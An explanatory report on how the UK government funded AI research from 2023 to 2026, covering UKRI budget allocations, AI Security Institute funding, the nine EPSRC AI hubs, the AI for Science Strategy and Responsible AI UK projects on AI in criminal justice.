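# How the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Funded AI Research Hubs, Responsible AI and AI Safety

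## Where the money comes from and who controls it

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the UK ministry responsible for research and artificial intelligence from February 2023 until July 2026, when the government broke it up. In those years it paid for most public AI research in Britain. Most of the money went through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public agency that gives grants to universities and companies. A much smaller sum went to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a body inside DSIT that tests advanced AI systems and funds research on making them safe. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

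UKRI is made up of seven research councils, each covering a group of disciplines, plus Innovate UK, which supports companies, and Research England, which funds English universities. The two councils that matter most for AI are the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds the nine AI research hubs, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), which funds a responsible AI programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID).

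### How a pound reaches a researcher

The Treasury sets departmental budgets several years at a time in a Spending Review. The 2025 review put £86 billion into public research and development for the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT's share was £58.5 billion, of which it planned to pass £38.6 billion to UKRI. UKRI divides its money among programmes and councils. A council then opens a competition by publishing a call that describes what it wants to fund. Researchers apply, reviewers score the applications, and the council makes an award to the winner's university, which employs the team and spends the money over several years. In October 2026, for example, UKRI (2026) announced awards to 20 Turing AI Fellows, whose projects range from personalised medicine to nuclear safety.

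UKRI awards some of its money without a competition. Research England pays universities block grants that depend largely on past assessments of their research quality, and each university decides how to use its grant. Some of this money certainly goes to computer science departments, but UKRI's budget does not show how much.

Ministers set the total budget and broad priorities, and UKRI chooses the projects. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the then science secretary, Kendall (2025), said that DSIT held UKRI to published objectives with measurable results to hit each year. The exception is the part of UKRI's budget that pays for specific activities it carries out on DSIT's behalf, which the department has already chosen. The National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026) lists three key audit risks for DSIT in 2025–26, all concerning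 UKRI. One is that universities might not use grants for their intended purposes.

Funding through AISI takes a shorter route because the institute was a directorate of DSIT, not a separate agency, and its budget was a line in the department's own plans. It spends the money on its own research and testing, and on grants to outside researchers.

Funding figures in this field measure different things and need not agree. An allocation is what a body plans to spend or is given to spend under a plan. A ceiling, usually marked by the words "up to", is the most that a programme will pay out. An award is money that a funder has committed to a particular project, and outturn is what a body actually spent. DSIT's planned allocation to UKRI for 2025–26 was £8.8 billion, which excludes some programmes, while the National Audit Office attributes to UKRI 64% of the £15.5 billion that DSIT spent that year,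 or about £9.9 billion. Governments also announce the same money more than once. The February 2026 press release *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026) lists up to £137 million for AI in science and £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer. According to its endnotes, the £137 million was announced in November 2025 and the £36 million in January 2026.

### Capabilities, responsible AI and AI safety

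Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to apply them to new tasks. A typical example is a UKRI competition on adopting AI across science and engineering, which funds projects that pair AI specialists with experts in another discipline to work on that discipline's research problems.

Responsible AI is research on how to design and use AI fairly, accountably and lawfully, and it mostly concerns systems already in use. The BRAID programme places fellows in government departments and the communications regulator Ofcom, where they work on topics such as intellectual property and public trust in AI-generated information.

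AI safety research deals with serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether caused by misuse or by unintended behaviour. For instance, the AI Security Institute measured how well different models perform cyber attack and defence tasks, to learn how quickly a dangerous skill spreads. It found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, roughly matched the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Two branches of safety research recur in British funding. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Systemic AI safety research aims to protect the institutions and infrastructure where people deploy AI, rather than change the model itself.

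The boundary between capabilities and safety research is blurry, and UKRI's categories do not follow it, so nobody can divide the budget between the two by reading the labels. UKRI's AI framework lists "explainable" AI, meaning systems whose outputs people can understand, under both technology development and responsible AI. The same project could therefore plausibly sit under either heading.

### The budget for 2026 to 2030

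Since April 2026, UKRI has organised its money by purpose into four categories it calls buckets. The figures below are planned allocations from UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published in December 2025, and its later plan for 2026–27.

| Bucket | What it pays for | 2026–27 | Four years to March 2030 | Named AI line, four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Curiosity-driven research | Projects that researchers propose themselves; block grants to English universities | £3,653m | £14.5bn | – |
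| 2. Government and societal priorities | Targeted programmes, many of them for sectors in the government's Industrial Strategy | £1,924m | £8.3bn | £1,133m |
| 3. Innovative companies | Help for firms to start and grow | £1,638m | £7.4bn | £452m |
| 4. Underpinning capabilities | Institutes, training, infrastructure, international partnerships | £2,004m | £8.4bn | – |
| Total | | £9,220m | £38.6bn | £1,585m |

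The two AI lines total about £1.58 billion, or 4% of UKRI's total budget. Ministers and UKRI have publicly rounded this up to "£1.6 billion" or "over £1.6 billion". The line for targeted research rises from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30. UKRI's whole budget grows by about 8% between those two years, so targeted AI research goes from roughly 1.6% of the agency's annual budget to 4%.

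The reason for the increase is less clear. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), an advocacy group, complained that UKRI had not explained how it decided the amounts for each sector. CaSE's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) also states that AI rises from 15% to 32% of bucket two, but those percentages fit the part of the bucket reserved for Industrial Strategy sectors. AI's share of the whole bucket rises from about 7% (£143 million of £1,924 million) to roughly 18% in 2029–30.

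The £1.58 billion is best read as a minimum. It excludes £750 million for a national supercomputing service at Edinburgh, which UKRI lists separately. The machine will serve both AI research and other sciences, so counting all or none of its cost as AI spending would be misleading. The total also excludes AI projects that win ordinary grants from bucket one and doctoral training paid for from bucket four. UKRI acknowledges that the targeted money is only part of what it will invest in AI, but does not give a figure for the rest.

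In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published a separate table of its research plans that gives AISI £60 million in each of the four years, confirming the commonly cited figure. The total of £240 million is about 15% of UKRI's two AI lines. The same table shows £66 million for 2025–26, so DSIT planned a £6 million cut followed by a flat budget, which inflation would erode. A footnote describes the funding as enough "to maintain current operations". DSIT evidently did not plan for AISI to grow, although funding for UKRI's targeted AI research would nearly triple.

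The table also lists £1.22 billion over the four years for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate funder of high-risk research, but does not split that sum by subject.

All of these figures can change. DSIT called its figures a guide and reserved the right to shift money between years, take it from programmes that underspend, and drop work that performs poorly. UKRI manages its own budget in the same way.

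### Why earlier years are no help

The published budget does not show whether the £143 million for targeted AI research in 2026–27 is more or less than UKRI spent the year before. UKRI used to settle a total for each council, but it now allocates money by purpose, with programmes that cut across councils. *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that the agency will no longer confirm an overall settlement for any of its councils. It gives a breakdown by council only for curiosity-driven research. Money that EPSRC once spent on AI might now appear in any of the four buckets, and UKRI says that readers therefore cannot compare the new allocations with the old ones.

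Where several councils have a strong interest in a field, as with AI, UKRI will run a single programme across all of them, according to its *2026 budget allocations* (2026). Charlotte Deane, who also heads EPSRC, is responsible for the AI programme. Councils still deliver many of the individual schemes, but UKRI now makes decisions about targeted AI money at a level above them.

Still, UKRI could have recalculated a few past years under the new headings, and CaSE asked for more effort of this kind. Without those figures, outsiders cannot test the government's description of the £1.6 billion as a "record", though it may well be one. The steep rise to £397 million is a valid comparison because it is measured within the new system.

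### What UKRI intends to do with the AI money

In February 2026 UKRI published its AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework, the agency's first AI strategy. It names six priorities:

- technology development and future foundations
- AI transforming research
- AI skills and talent
- innovation and adoption, for economic growth and societal benefit
- responsible and trustworthy AI
- data and infrastructure for AI

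The framework gives no sum for any of its six priorities. UKRI wants Britain to lead in "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, and it also wants trustworthy systems in regulated industries, but it is unclear how it would trade one against the other. Most of the priorities concern building AI, applying it or training people to do so, and only one is chiefly about responsibility or safety, though these counts are a poor guide to how the money will be divided.

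UKRI promised in the framework to publish a delivery plan "shortly". In July, UKRI (2026) issued a plan for the whole agency. Its AI section restates the six priorities and lists actions for them. UKRI will set up Fundamental AI Research Labs for novel work, give at least 90% of the doctoral students it funds access to AI training, and open at least four new supercomputing services. The section does not allocate money to any of the priorities. As of early December 2026, UKRI does not appear to have published a separate delivery plan for AI, so the division of the £1.58 billion between the priorities remains unknown.

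### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government announced that it was abolishing DSIT. Science, innovation and oversight of UKRI went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST, or DBIST in some documents). According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government will lead the overall strategy. Online safety and telecoms went to the culture department.

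The government argued that technology is not a separate sector and belongs with the departments that can use it. The science minister, Chris McDonald, told MPs in October that the change would help Britain turn research into commercial products, a long-standing weakness.

The main consequence for AI research is that different ministers are now responsible for the two routes. Before July, one secretary of state was responsible for both UKRI and AISI and could, in principle, have moved money from general AI research to AI safety. That would now take an agreement between two departments or a decision by the Treasury. Strategy and funding are also now split, since the Cabinet Office leads on AI policy while BIST oversees the agency with most of the research money.

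In October, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT. UKRI has edited its December 2025 budget page, which now credits BIST with allocations made nine months before BIST existed.

### Effects on the budgets so far

The reorganisation seems to have changed little. Alexandra Jones, a senior BIST official, told MPs on 21 October that it had altered neither the research budget nor the way UKRI's funding works (Salmon, 2026, *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*). The same month, UKRI said that the £86 billion commitment stood and opened a voluntary exit scheme for its own staff.

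Other demands on public money, mainly defence, are putting pressure on the research budget. In June the government decided to take 1% from every department's capital budget over four years, and the October Budget took a further 1% from 2027–28 onwards. Research counts as capital spending in the national accounts. Coe (2026) estimated in *The Budget* that BIST would lose around £1 billion from a four-year capital allocation of £62 billion. Departments were still negotiating some details of that allocation after the break-up of DSIT. Nobody has said how much of the loss will fall on UKRI or on its AI budget lines, but UKRI takes the largest share of BIST's capital budget and is unlikely to avoid cuts entirely.

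A different £1 billion, which Burnham has promised through UKRI for "world-leading clusters" of research and industry, may matter more for AI. It is not new money. McDonald told MPs that it would come from reprioritising UKRI's existing work and "clearly" not from curiosity-driven research. Salmon understood Jones to mean that existing commitments in buckets two and three, which hold both AI lines, would have to shift towards the clusters. AI could gain because it is one of the government's favoured sectors, or it could lose funding to clusters in other industries.

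In the run-up to the Budget, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), on top of the £240 million DSIT had planned to give it over four years. If all of the new money is for the period before March 2030, AISI's planned budget for those years rises to £360 million.

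## The nine AI research hubs and AI for science

In February 2024 EPSRC awarded £80 million to nine AI research hubs, each a group of universities that works on one broad theme for five years. Three hubs study the mathematics and computation behind AI, and six develop AI for science, engineering and real-world data. UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* lists them alongside smaller awards for responsible AI and a research partnership with the United States.

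The table follows UKRI's descriptions. The last column marks hubs whose stated aim mentions trustworthiness, responsibility, security or robustness. The first three rows are the mathematical hubs.

| Hub | Lead university | Director | Subject | Stated aim | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlangen | Oxford | Michael Bronstein | Mathematical foundations | Use geometry, topology and probability to improve AI methods | – |
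| ProbAI | Lancaster | Paul Fearnhead | Probabilistic AI | Build probability models and measures of uncertainty into AI methods | – |
| INFORMED-AI | Bristol | Sidharth Jaggi | Networks of AI systems | Develop theory and algorithms for distributed systems that are effective, resilient and trustworthy | Yes |
| AIchemy | Liverpool and Imperial | Andrew Cooper and Kim Jelfs | Chemistry | Combine AI, chemistry and self-directing laboratory robots to make chemical discoveries | – |
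| APRIL | Edinburgh | Themis Prodromakis | Electronics | Shorten the development of new materials, microchips and electronic systems | – |
| AI4CI | Bristol | Seth Bullock | Collective intelligence | Use real-time data to support individuals and national agencies | – |
| CHAI | Edinburgh | Sotirios Tsaftaris | Cause and effect in health data | Predict outcomes and personalise treatments | – |
| Generative models | UCL | David Barber | Generative AI | Make tools for building responsible generative models | Yes |
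| National Edge AI Hub | Newcastle | Rajiv Ranjan | AI that runs near the source of its data | Make such AI more secure and robust, especially against cyber threats | Yes |

The marks are based on a sentence or two of UKRI's wording, and the universities' own descriptions would add at least three more marks. Lancaster University's *Lancaster leads on new £9 million mathematics for AI research hub* promises methods reliable enough for safety-critical uses. Edinburgh wants CHAI to make AI in healthcare safer, and Durham University (2024), a partner in the Erlangen hub, expects it to enable "more effective, reliable and safe AI systems".

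### How EPSRC chose the hubs

EPSRC ran two competitions. UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* offered up to £20 million for three hubs, and its *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* offered up to £60 million for six. In both, a panel read short outlines and chose the teams that could submit full proposals, due in June 2023. Expert reviewers then assessed the proposals, and an interview panel questioned the teams whose proposals had enough support from the reviewers.

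The applied competition had separate streams for science and for real-world data. Twelve teams reached the second stage in the science stream, according to UKRI's *Artificial Intelligence hubs for Scientific and Engineering Research* (2023), and only AIchemy and APRIL won. Four of the twelve had proposed work on chemistry, and EPSRC, which had said it wanted a range of fields, funded one of them. The losing bids covered subjects such as battery materials, quantum physics and robotics in healthcare.

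EPSRC gave the most weight to three criteria: the quality of the research, the strength of the team and its partners, and how well the bid fitted the call. National importance came next, followed by resources and management. EPSRC had no separate criterion for safety, but it assessed plans for responsible innovation as one of four points under research quality. The mathematical call listed interpretability and robustness as example topics, alongside others such as optimisation. It also excluded bids that only applied existing AI methods to a new area. Applied hubs had to plan their research with the people who would use it.

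### How a hub works

EPSRC required every hub to start by 1 February 2024 and allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances. Imperial College London's *CHAI* accordingly gives the hub's end date as 31 January 2029.

Each hub is mostly a network of universities. The Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs* lists four to twelve universities for each of the nine hubs, and Imperial is in seven. The funding and team at any one university can therefore be small. Durham's £1 million share of the Erlangen hub supports two postdoctoral researchers and two PhD students. AI4CI will fund two postdocs and one PhD student over five years in a financial technology group at Bristol, according to FEL's *Funding award* (2024).

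Both calls prohibited hubs from spending the grant on PhD studentships, but students could join a hub if somebody else paid for them and the core research did not depend on their work. The Erlangen hub plans to train at least 13 PhD students, and industrial partners are helping to pay for them. The University of Oxford (2024) puts the partners' total contribution at £2 million, including staff time and training. CHAI has also worked with a company, Sibel Health. In March 2026, *Fully Funded PhD* (Tsaftaris, 2026) advertised a studentship on monitoring patients after surgery that included a placement there.

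EPSRC expected hubs to add partners over time, and at least one has. The National Edge AI Hub started with 12 universities and had 15 by early 2026, according to *Inside the National Edge AI Hub* (Awdry, 2026), a consultancy's interview with the hub's director. Edge AI runs on or near devices such as cameras, vehicles and drones, where a faulty sensor or a cyber attack can corrupt the data it relies on. The hub directs companies to whichever university has the right test facilities. It usually adapts an existing general-purpose model to the task instead of training one from scratch.

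Hubs also award small grants. Each applied hub could request up to £1 million for flexible spending, including on new partners and on turning research into usable tools. The University of Liverpool reported that AIchemy's first competition for early-stage ideas attracted 42 applications, and that the hub divided £200,000 among ten of them. AIchemy set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for a further round. According to *Research Call*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, CHAI planned to spend about £250,000 on three to five projects in its second round, each normally lasting six to nine months.

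Every hub has to set its own performance measures and report to EPSRC twice a year. EPSRC can withhold payments if the reports are late or inadequate.

### What each hub received

Sources for five of the hubs report £12 million each from EPSRC, more than the £8.9 million each hub would get from an equal split of £80 million. Dunning's *Imperial and Liverpool to lead UK's flagship £12m AI for Chemistry Hub* gives the £12 million figure for AIchemy, and the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation* gives it for CHAI and APRIL. FEL reports the same amount for AI4CI, as does Awdry for the edge AI hub. Those five awards would total £60 million, the full amount meant for six hubs.

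The £12 million is almost certainly the full economic cost of a hub, which includes academics' time, buildings and administration as well as direct spending. EPSRC pays 80% of that cost and the universities must cover the rest. The call capped the full cost of an applied hub at £12 million, so EPSRC's share could not exceed £9.6 million.

The mathematical hubs fit the same explanation. EPSRC limited its share of each to between £6 million and £8 million. Lancaster University reports £8.5 million from EPSRC for ProbAI, but this exceeds the limit, so it is probably the full cost too. Durham University reports £10 million for Erlangen. The University of Bristol's *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative* reports £21 million for the university's two hubs. Subtracting £12 million for AI4CI leaves £9 million for INFORMED-AI.

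| Hub | Reported value | Estimated EPSRC award (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIchemy, AI4CI, APRIL, CHAI, National Edge AI Hub | £12m each | £9.6m each |
| Generative models | £12m (assumed) | £9.6m |
| Erlangen | £10m | £8.0m |
| INFORMED-AI | £9m (by subtraction) | £7.2m |
| ProbAI | £8.5m | £6.8m |
| Total | £99.5m | £79.6m |

The estimated awards in the table add up to almost exactly £80 million. If the reported values were all EPSRC money, they would total £87.5 million even without the UCL hub. The individual awards are still estimates, and the UCL figure assumes that its hub cost the maximum.

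Partners also contribute to the hubs, in addition to EPSRC's funding. Dunning reports £19 million from partners for AIchemy, about twice the estimated EPSRC award, while ProbAI's partners pledged just over £1 million. EPSRC allowed partners to contribute in kind, for example by lending staff or equipment, so these sums are not all cash.

### ProbAI: how sure is the prediction?

A neural network that looks for disease in medical scans usually gives each answer a confidence score. This score can be far too high, particularly for scans unlike those in the training data. Probabilistic AI is meant to produce reliable scores. The project summary *ProbAI* (2024) describes the approach as embedding probability models and measures of uncertainty within AI methods.

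The textbook approach is to consider many possible versions of a model instead of settling on one. Each version has its own parameters, θ, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. The method weights each version by how plausible it is given the training data, D, and averages their predictions for an outcome y in a new case x:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This average does not show how much the individual predictions differ. Suppose two versions fit the data equally well, and one gives a patient a 90% chance of recovery while the other gives 30%. The average is 60%, just as it would be if both gave 60%. In the first case, more data could show the doctor which version is right. If both give 60%, the remaining doubt comes from the illness itself, at least according to these models, and more data of the same kind would help little.

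If recovery is scored as 1 and non-recovery as 0, the variance of the outcome is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both cases. Disagreement between the versions accounts for 0.09 of that variance in the case where they disagree, and none in the case where they agree.

The main obstacle is that a large model can have billions of parameters, so nobody can calculate the integral exactly, and approximations that take little compute can bring back the overconfidence the method was meant to remove. ProbAI therefore aims to develop algorithms that are mathematically rigorous but practical for large models. Lancaster University expects the work to have uses from weather forecasting to cyber security. It also expects the work to make models more accurate, reduce their energy use and make their limits clearer, so the research could serve both capabilities and safety.

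### CHAI: would the treatment work?

Most machine learning finds patterns that help predict an outcome. CHAI Hub's *Revolutionising Healthcare AI* (2025) contrasts this with causal AI, which models how one event leads to another. The difference matters when someone uses a prediction to choose a treatment.

An invented hospital has 2,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. Treatment A is better for both groups, but doctors mostly reserve it for severe cases.

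| | Recovered on treatment A | Recovered on treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 540 of 900 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

A model that knows only which treatment each patient had will predict recovery rates of 63.5% for A and 85% for B. Those predictions are accurate, and they will stay accurate for new patients as long as doctors keep choosing treatments in the same way. A standard test of the model would find nothing wrong. But if the hospital took the predictions as advice and gave everyone B, recovery would fall from the present 74% to 65%:

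0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

Giving everyone A would raise it to 77.5%:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The model went wrong because patients on A were sicker to begin with. Statisticians write P(recovery | A) for the recovery rate among people who happened to receive A, here 63.5%, and P(recovery | do(A)) for the rate if doctors gave A to everyone, here 77.5%. Doctors need the second rate to choose a treatment, but ordinary prediction estimates the first.

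The correction was easy only because the hospital had recorded how ill each patient was. Without that information, more records of the same kind would not have fixed the error. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments by chance, but trials are expensive and often leave out the frailest patients. According to CHAI Hub (2025), CHAI's research themes include how to combine trials with ordinary health records when suggesting treatments, and how disease changes anatomy in medical images. The hub also works on counterfactuals, which are estimates of what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. These are harder to check than predictions because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments.

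### The AI for Science Strategy

In November 2025 the UK government set out a wider plan for AI in research. Its *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) promises up to £137 million for five priority fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. The government chose fields that matched its other strategies, and where it thought Britain was already strong and AI could speed up progress.

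Part of the strategy covers laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Its example is a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and discovered a new catalyst. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies and research, was to invite proposals for more such laboratories.

The other actions fall under three pillars:

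- **Data.** UKRI will aim to store and curate all useful data from experiments at its own facilities by 2030. It will also run three to five trials of ways to collect data that researchers rarely publish, such as failed experiments. The model is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists had built up over about 50 years. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.
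- **Compute.** Researchers can apply for time on the AI Research Resource, a group of national supercomputers. Small projects can get up to 10,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and large ones between 200,000 and 1 million. For its most urgent goals, the government will hand over about 80% of the system's capacity for two weeks.
- **People and culture.** The government aims to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers who can combine AI with another science within five years. It also wants more fellowships and larger mixed teams of scientists, engineers and AI specialists.

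The hubs already benefit from the national computers. CHAI supports a project by Edinburgh and Imperial that uses one of the small allocations to build a causal model of medical images. The strategy calls the hub model a success and promises more large grants of this type, but it gives no figures on what the AI hubs have produced.

The strategy's first "mission" is to be able, by 2030, to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days. The 100 days cover the laboratory stage, in which researchers identify a biological target, find a molecule that acts on it and check for likely harm. Testing in people comes afterwards and usually takes years. Much of the plan is to gather better data. DSIT has put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that measures how drug molecules attach to proteins, so that AI models can learn to predict how they will attach.

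Safety is a small part of the strategy. The government plans a framework for the safe use of AI systems that carry out whole research projects, but does not give this work a budget. The framework would cover the risk that these systems could help somebody misuse biology.

The strategy also does not divide the £137 million ceiling between pillars, fields or missions. The government describes the sum as part of £2 billion for AI between 2026 and 2030, but does not say whether any of it also counts towards the £1.6 billion figure that UKRI published the following month. Some overlap is likely because UKRI is responsible for several of the actions, though DSIT and the Sovereign AI Unit lead others. Adding the £137 million to the £1.6 billion could therefore count some money twice.

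### The Oxford and UCL laboratories

The hubs spread money across many universities and subjects. In June 2026 EPSRC concentrated up to £60 million for fundamental AI research in two laboratories. David Barber, who also directs the generative models hub, leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab at UCL, which will look for new designs for open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware. Jakob Foerster leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab at Oxford, which will study new ways for AI to learn, AI that works alongside people, and robots. Both labs will focus mainly on AI capabilities, although Foerster also wants AI that is "better aligned with human needs".

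Each laboratory initially received about £8 million. UKRI made the rest of the £60 million, up to £44 million, depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. The initial money includes £2 million per laboratory to train at least ten doctoral students, which the hub grants could not fund.

EPSRC had planned a single laboratory. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* offered the winner about £8 million at first and up to £32 million more after a review. UKRI presented the change to two laboratories sharing £60 million as an expansion. Total funding did increase, but an equal split would give each laboratory at most £30 million, a quarter less than the £40 million planned for one.

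### The Turing AI Fellows and the health hubs

The 20 Turing AI Fellows of October 2026 are a smaller investment in individual researchers. They probably won their awards in a competition that UKRI (2025) opened in July 2025 for established researchers from outside core AI who wanted to use AI in their own fields. The competition had a budget of £22 million, with awards of between £500,000 and about £2.2 million. If the whole budget went to the 20 fellows, the average award would be £1.1 million. The AI for Science Strategy lists this competition among schemes that the government had already funded, so its cost probably falls outside the £137 million.

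The five health hubs announced in November 2026 belong to a separate scheme. They do not add to the nine AI hubs, and their funding is not part of the £80 million.

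## Responsible AI UK and related programmes

The nine hubs mostly develop AI methods. UKRI also funds Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a consortium that studies how organisations should design, use and govern AI. The University of Southampton leads it. In June 2023 UKRI awarded it £31 million from the Technology Missions Fund, which supports AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology. RAi UK does some research itself, but it also runs funding competitions and passes much of its money on to other universities.

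The award was the largest item in a package that ministers announced in the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. A further £2 million funded 42 feasibility studies of tools that help businesses assess AI. The other £21 million had less to do with trustworthiness. Thirteen projects received £13 million to apply AI to climate goals, such as choosing better biofuel crops, and two Oxford professors received fellowships worth £8 million in total. According to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, one fellowship was for new mathematics of machine learning. The other was for medical imaging and included some work on ethics and trust.

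RAi UK now describes itself as a £35 million programme because UKRI added £4 million in May 2024. UKRI called RAi UK a four-year programme, but it began on 1 May 2023 and its largest grants can run until the end of March 2028, almost five years later.

### What RAi UK pays for

RAi UK divides its research projects into six types, and it also funds training and new companies.

| Type | Purpose | Start | Number or value |
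|---|---|---|---|
| Impact accelerator | Turn existing research into usable tools | December 2023 | – |
| International partnerships | Work with research organisations abroad | February 2024 | – |
| Satellite | Study public views of AI, and AI's effect on productivity | April 2024 | £1.4m |
| Keystone | Large projects across several disciplines | May 2024 | 3 projects, £10.5m |
| Skills | Produce courses and teaching materials | September 2024 | 6 projects |
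| Cornerstone | Small projects led by RAi UK's own postdocs | By 2025 | – |
| Enterprise fellowships | Help researchers start companies | By 2025 | 3 fellows |
| Collaboration | Short joint projects | January 2026 | 11 projects, almost £200,000 in total |

*Vision to Reality* (2024), RAi UK's first annual report, gives the amount paid into projects as over £17 million in one place and over £15 million in another. The higher figure, which RAi UK (2026) repeated when it announced the collaboration grants in January 2026, is about half of the £35 million. RAi UK also employs researchers and runs events and policy work, which presumably account for much of the rest.

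Some of the money pays for AI products. One enterprise fellow is developing a tool to predict dementia early. Another, whose grant covers new graphics processors, is automating the detection of damaged bananas. Both must follow responsible AI principles, but their projects are capabilities research.

The keystone projects are the core of the programme. RAi UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023) offered each project between £2 million and £3.5 million, at 80% of the full cost, for up to 47 months. Teams had to combine technical and non-technical disciplines and reserve a fifth of their money and time for joint work with other projects. RAi UK would help them define this joint work later.

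UKRI announced the winners in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. The three keystone projects received £10.5 million of the £12 million, or about £3.5 million each, and two satellite projects received £750,000 and £650,000. UKRI had already included the £10.5 million in the previous year's £31 million.

UKRI said that the projects covered health and social care, law enforcement and financial services, but none of the three keystones it described is about finance:

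- **PROBabLE Futures**, under Northumbria University, examines AI in policing and the courts.
- **AdSoLve**, under Queen Mary University of London, tests large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in medicine and law.
- **PHAWM**, under the University of Glasgow, builds tools that let people without technical training audit an AI system. Its test cases come from health, media, cultural heritage and collaborative writing.

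### PROBabLE Futures: how an error travels from police to court

PROBabLE Futures studies "probabilistic" AI, whose outputs are likely but not certain to be right. These outputs include face matches, reoffending risk scores and LLM-generated text. The project reports £3.4 million in funding, while Northumbria University calls it a £4.2 million project. The larger figure is probably the full cost, since UK research councils usually fund 80% of a project's full cost, which here would be £3.36 million.

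Marion Oswald, who leads the project, worries that police may use a tool in one part of the justice system while its output changes somebody's life in another. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, worked out how this could happen in England and Wales. They identified 15 policing tasks that LLMs could take on within five years, and 17 risks. Several of the tasks could follow one another in a single case, as in this invented example:

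1. Police record an interview with a witness, and a tool transcribes it.
2. An LLM turns the transcript into a statement in chronological order. It adds that the witness saw the suspect's face, which she never said.
3. Another tool searches all the statements for passages that support each other, and lists the false detail as corroboration.
4. An LLM drafts the police report. A prosecutor has to judge whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, sees a stronger case than really exists, and charges the suspect.
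5. The defence may compare the statement with the recording. If it does not, the court may convict on false evidence.

The same mistake can also ruin a sound case, because the court may stop believing a truthful witness if defence lawyers find one invented sentence. More than 90% of criminal cases end in a magistrates' court, where the same people decide what evidence to admit and whether the defendant is guilty. Magistrates must disregard evidence they exclude, but Calder and colleagues point out that it could still influence them.

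The uncertainty tends to disappear along the way. A transcription tool may have been unsure of a word, but the prosecutor reads a plain sentence. Errors also accumulate, an effect that Lawal, in *AI for intelligence, investigations and public protection*, calls "chaining". Suppose four tools in a row each introduce a serious error in 2% of cases, independently of one another, and nobody corrects any of them. The share of cases with at least one error is then:

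1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who checks an AI tool's output and remains responsible for it. For *AI in policing* (2026), Northumbria University researchers interviewed police officers, lawyers, officials and technology vendors between May 2025 and January 2026. They report that the human check often exists in name only, and warn that people may stop checking a tool once it is almost always right.

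A more accurate tool could therefore let more errors through. In a hypothetical example, if a tool makes mistakes in 10% of statements and officers catch nine out of ten, 1% of statements still contain an error. If a newer tool makes mistakes in only 2% but officers catch one in five, the figure rises to 1.6%. The interviews give good reason to suspect such an effect, but measuring it would take an experiment.

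The team also mapped AI tools in the justice system and found 70. Police and other agencies were using 27 in live work and trialling or piloting about 34. *England and Wales*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, counts only 27 in trials, probably because it lists experiments separately. Around 40% of the tools use generative AI for at least one task.

Some tools are clearly useful. Lawal describes a voice assistant for non-emergency calls to one large police force. The share of callers who gave up fell from 63% to under 1%, although the force had also brought in new leadership, training and procedures. The researchers also found that transcription and redaction tools helped where forces had designed and tested them carefully, but they complain that adoption is moving faster than the rules for it.

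The mapping shows how widely agencies use AI, but not how often it causes injustice. Calder and colleagues' 42 examples of harm are scenarios that follow from the risks, not a count of real cases.

The team's next step is to test AI evidence in front of jurors in two mock trials, the first of which it has now held. Before running them, it asked experts in policing, law, psychology and linguistics to look for weaknesses in its scenarios. RAi UK reports that the experts worried less about the algorithms than about the investigation around them, because a jury focused on how a tool works might overlook that the police had gathered little other evidence. The experts were more comfortable with AI transcription, which a court can check against the recording, than with using AI to search for an object based on a witness's description.

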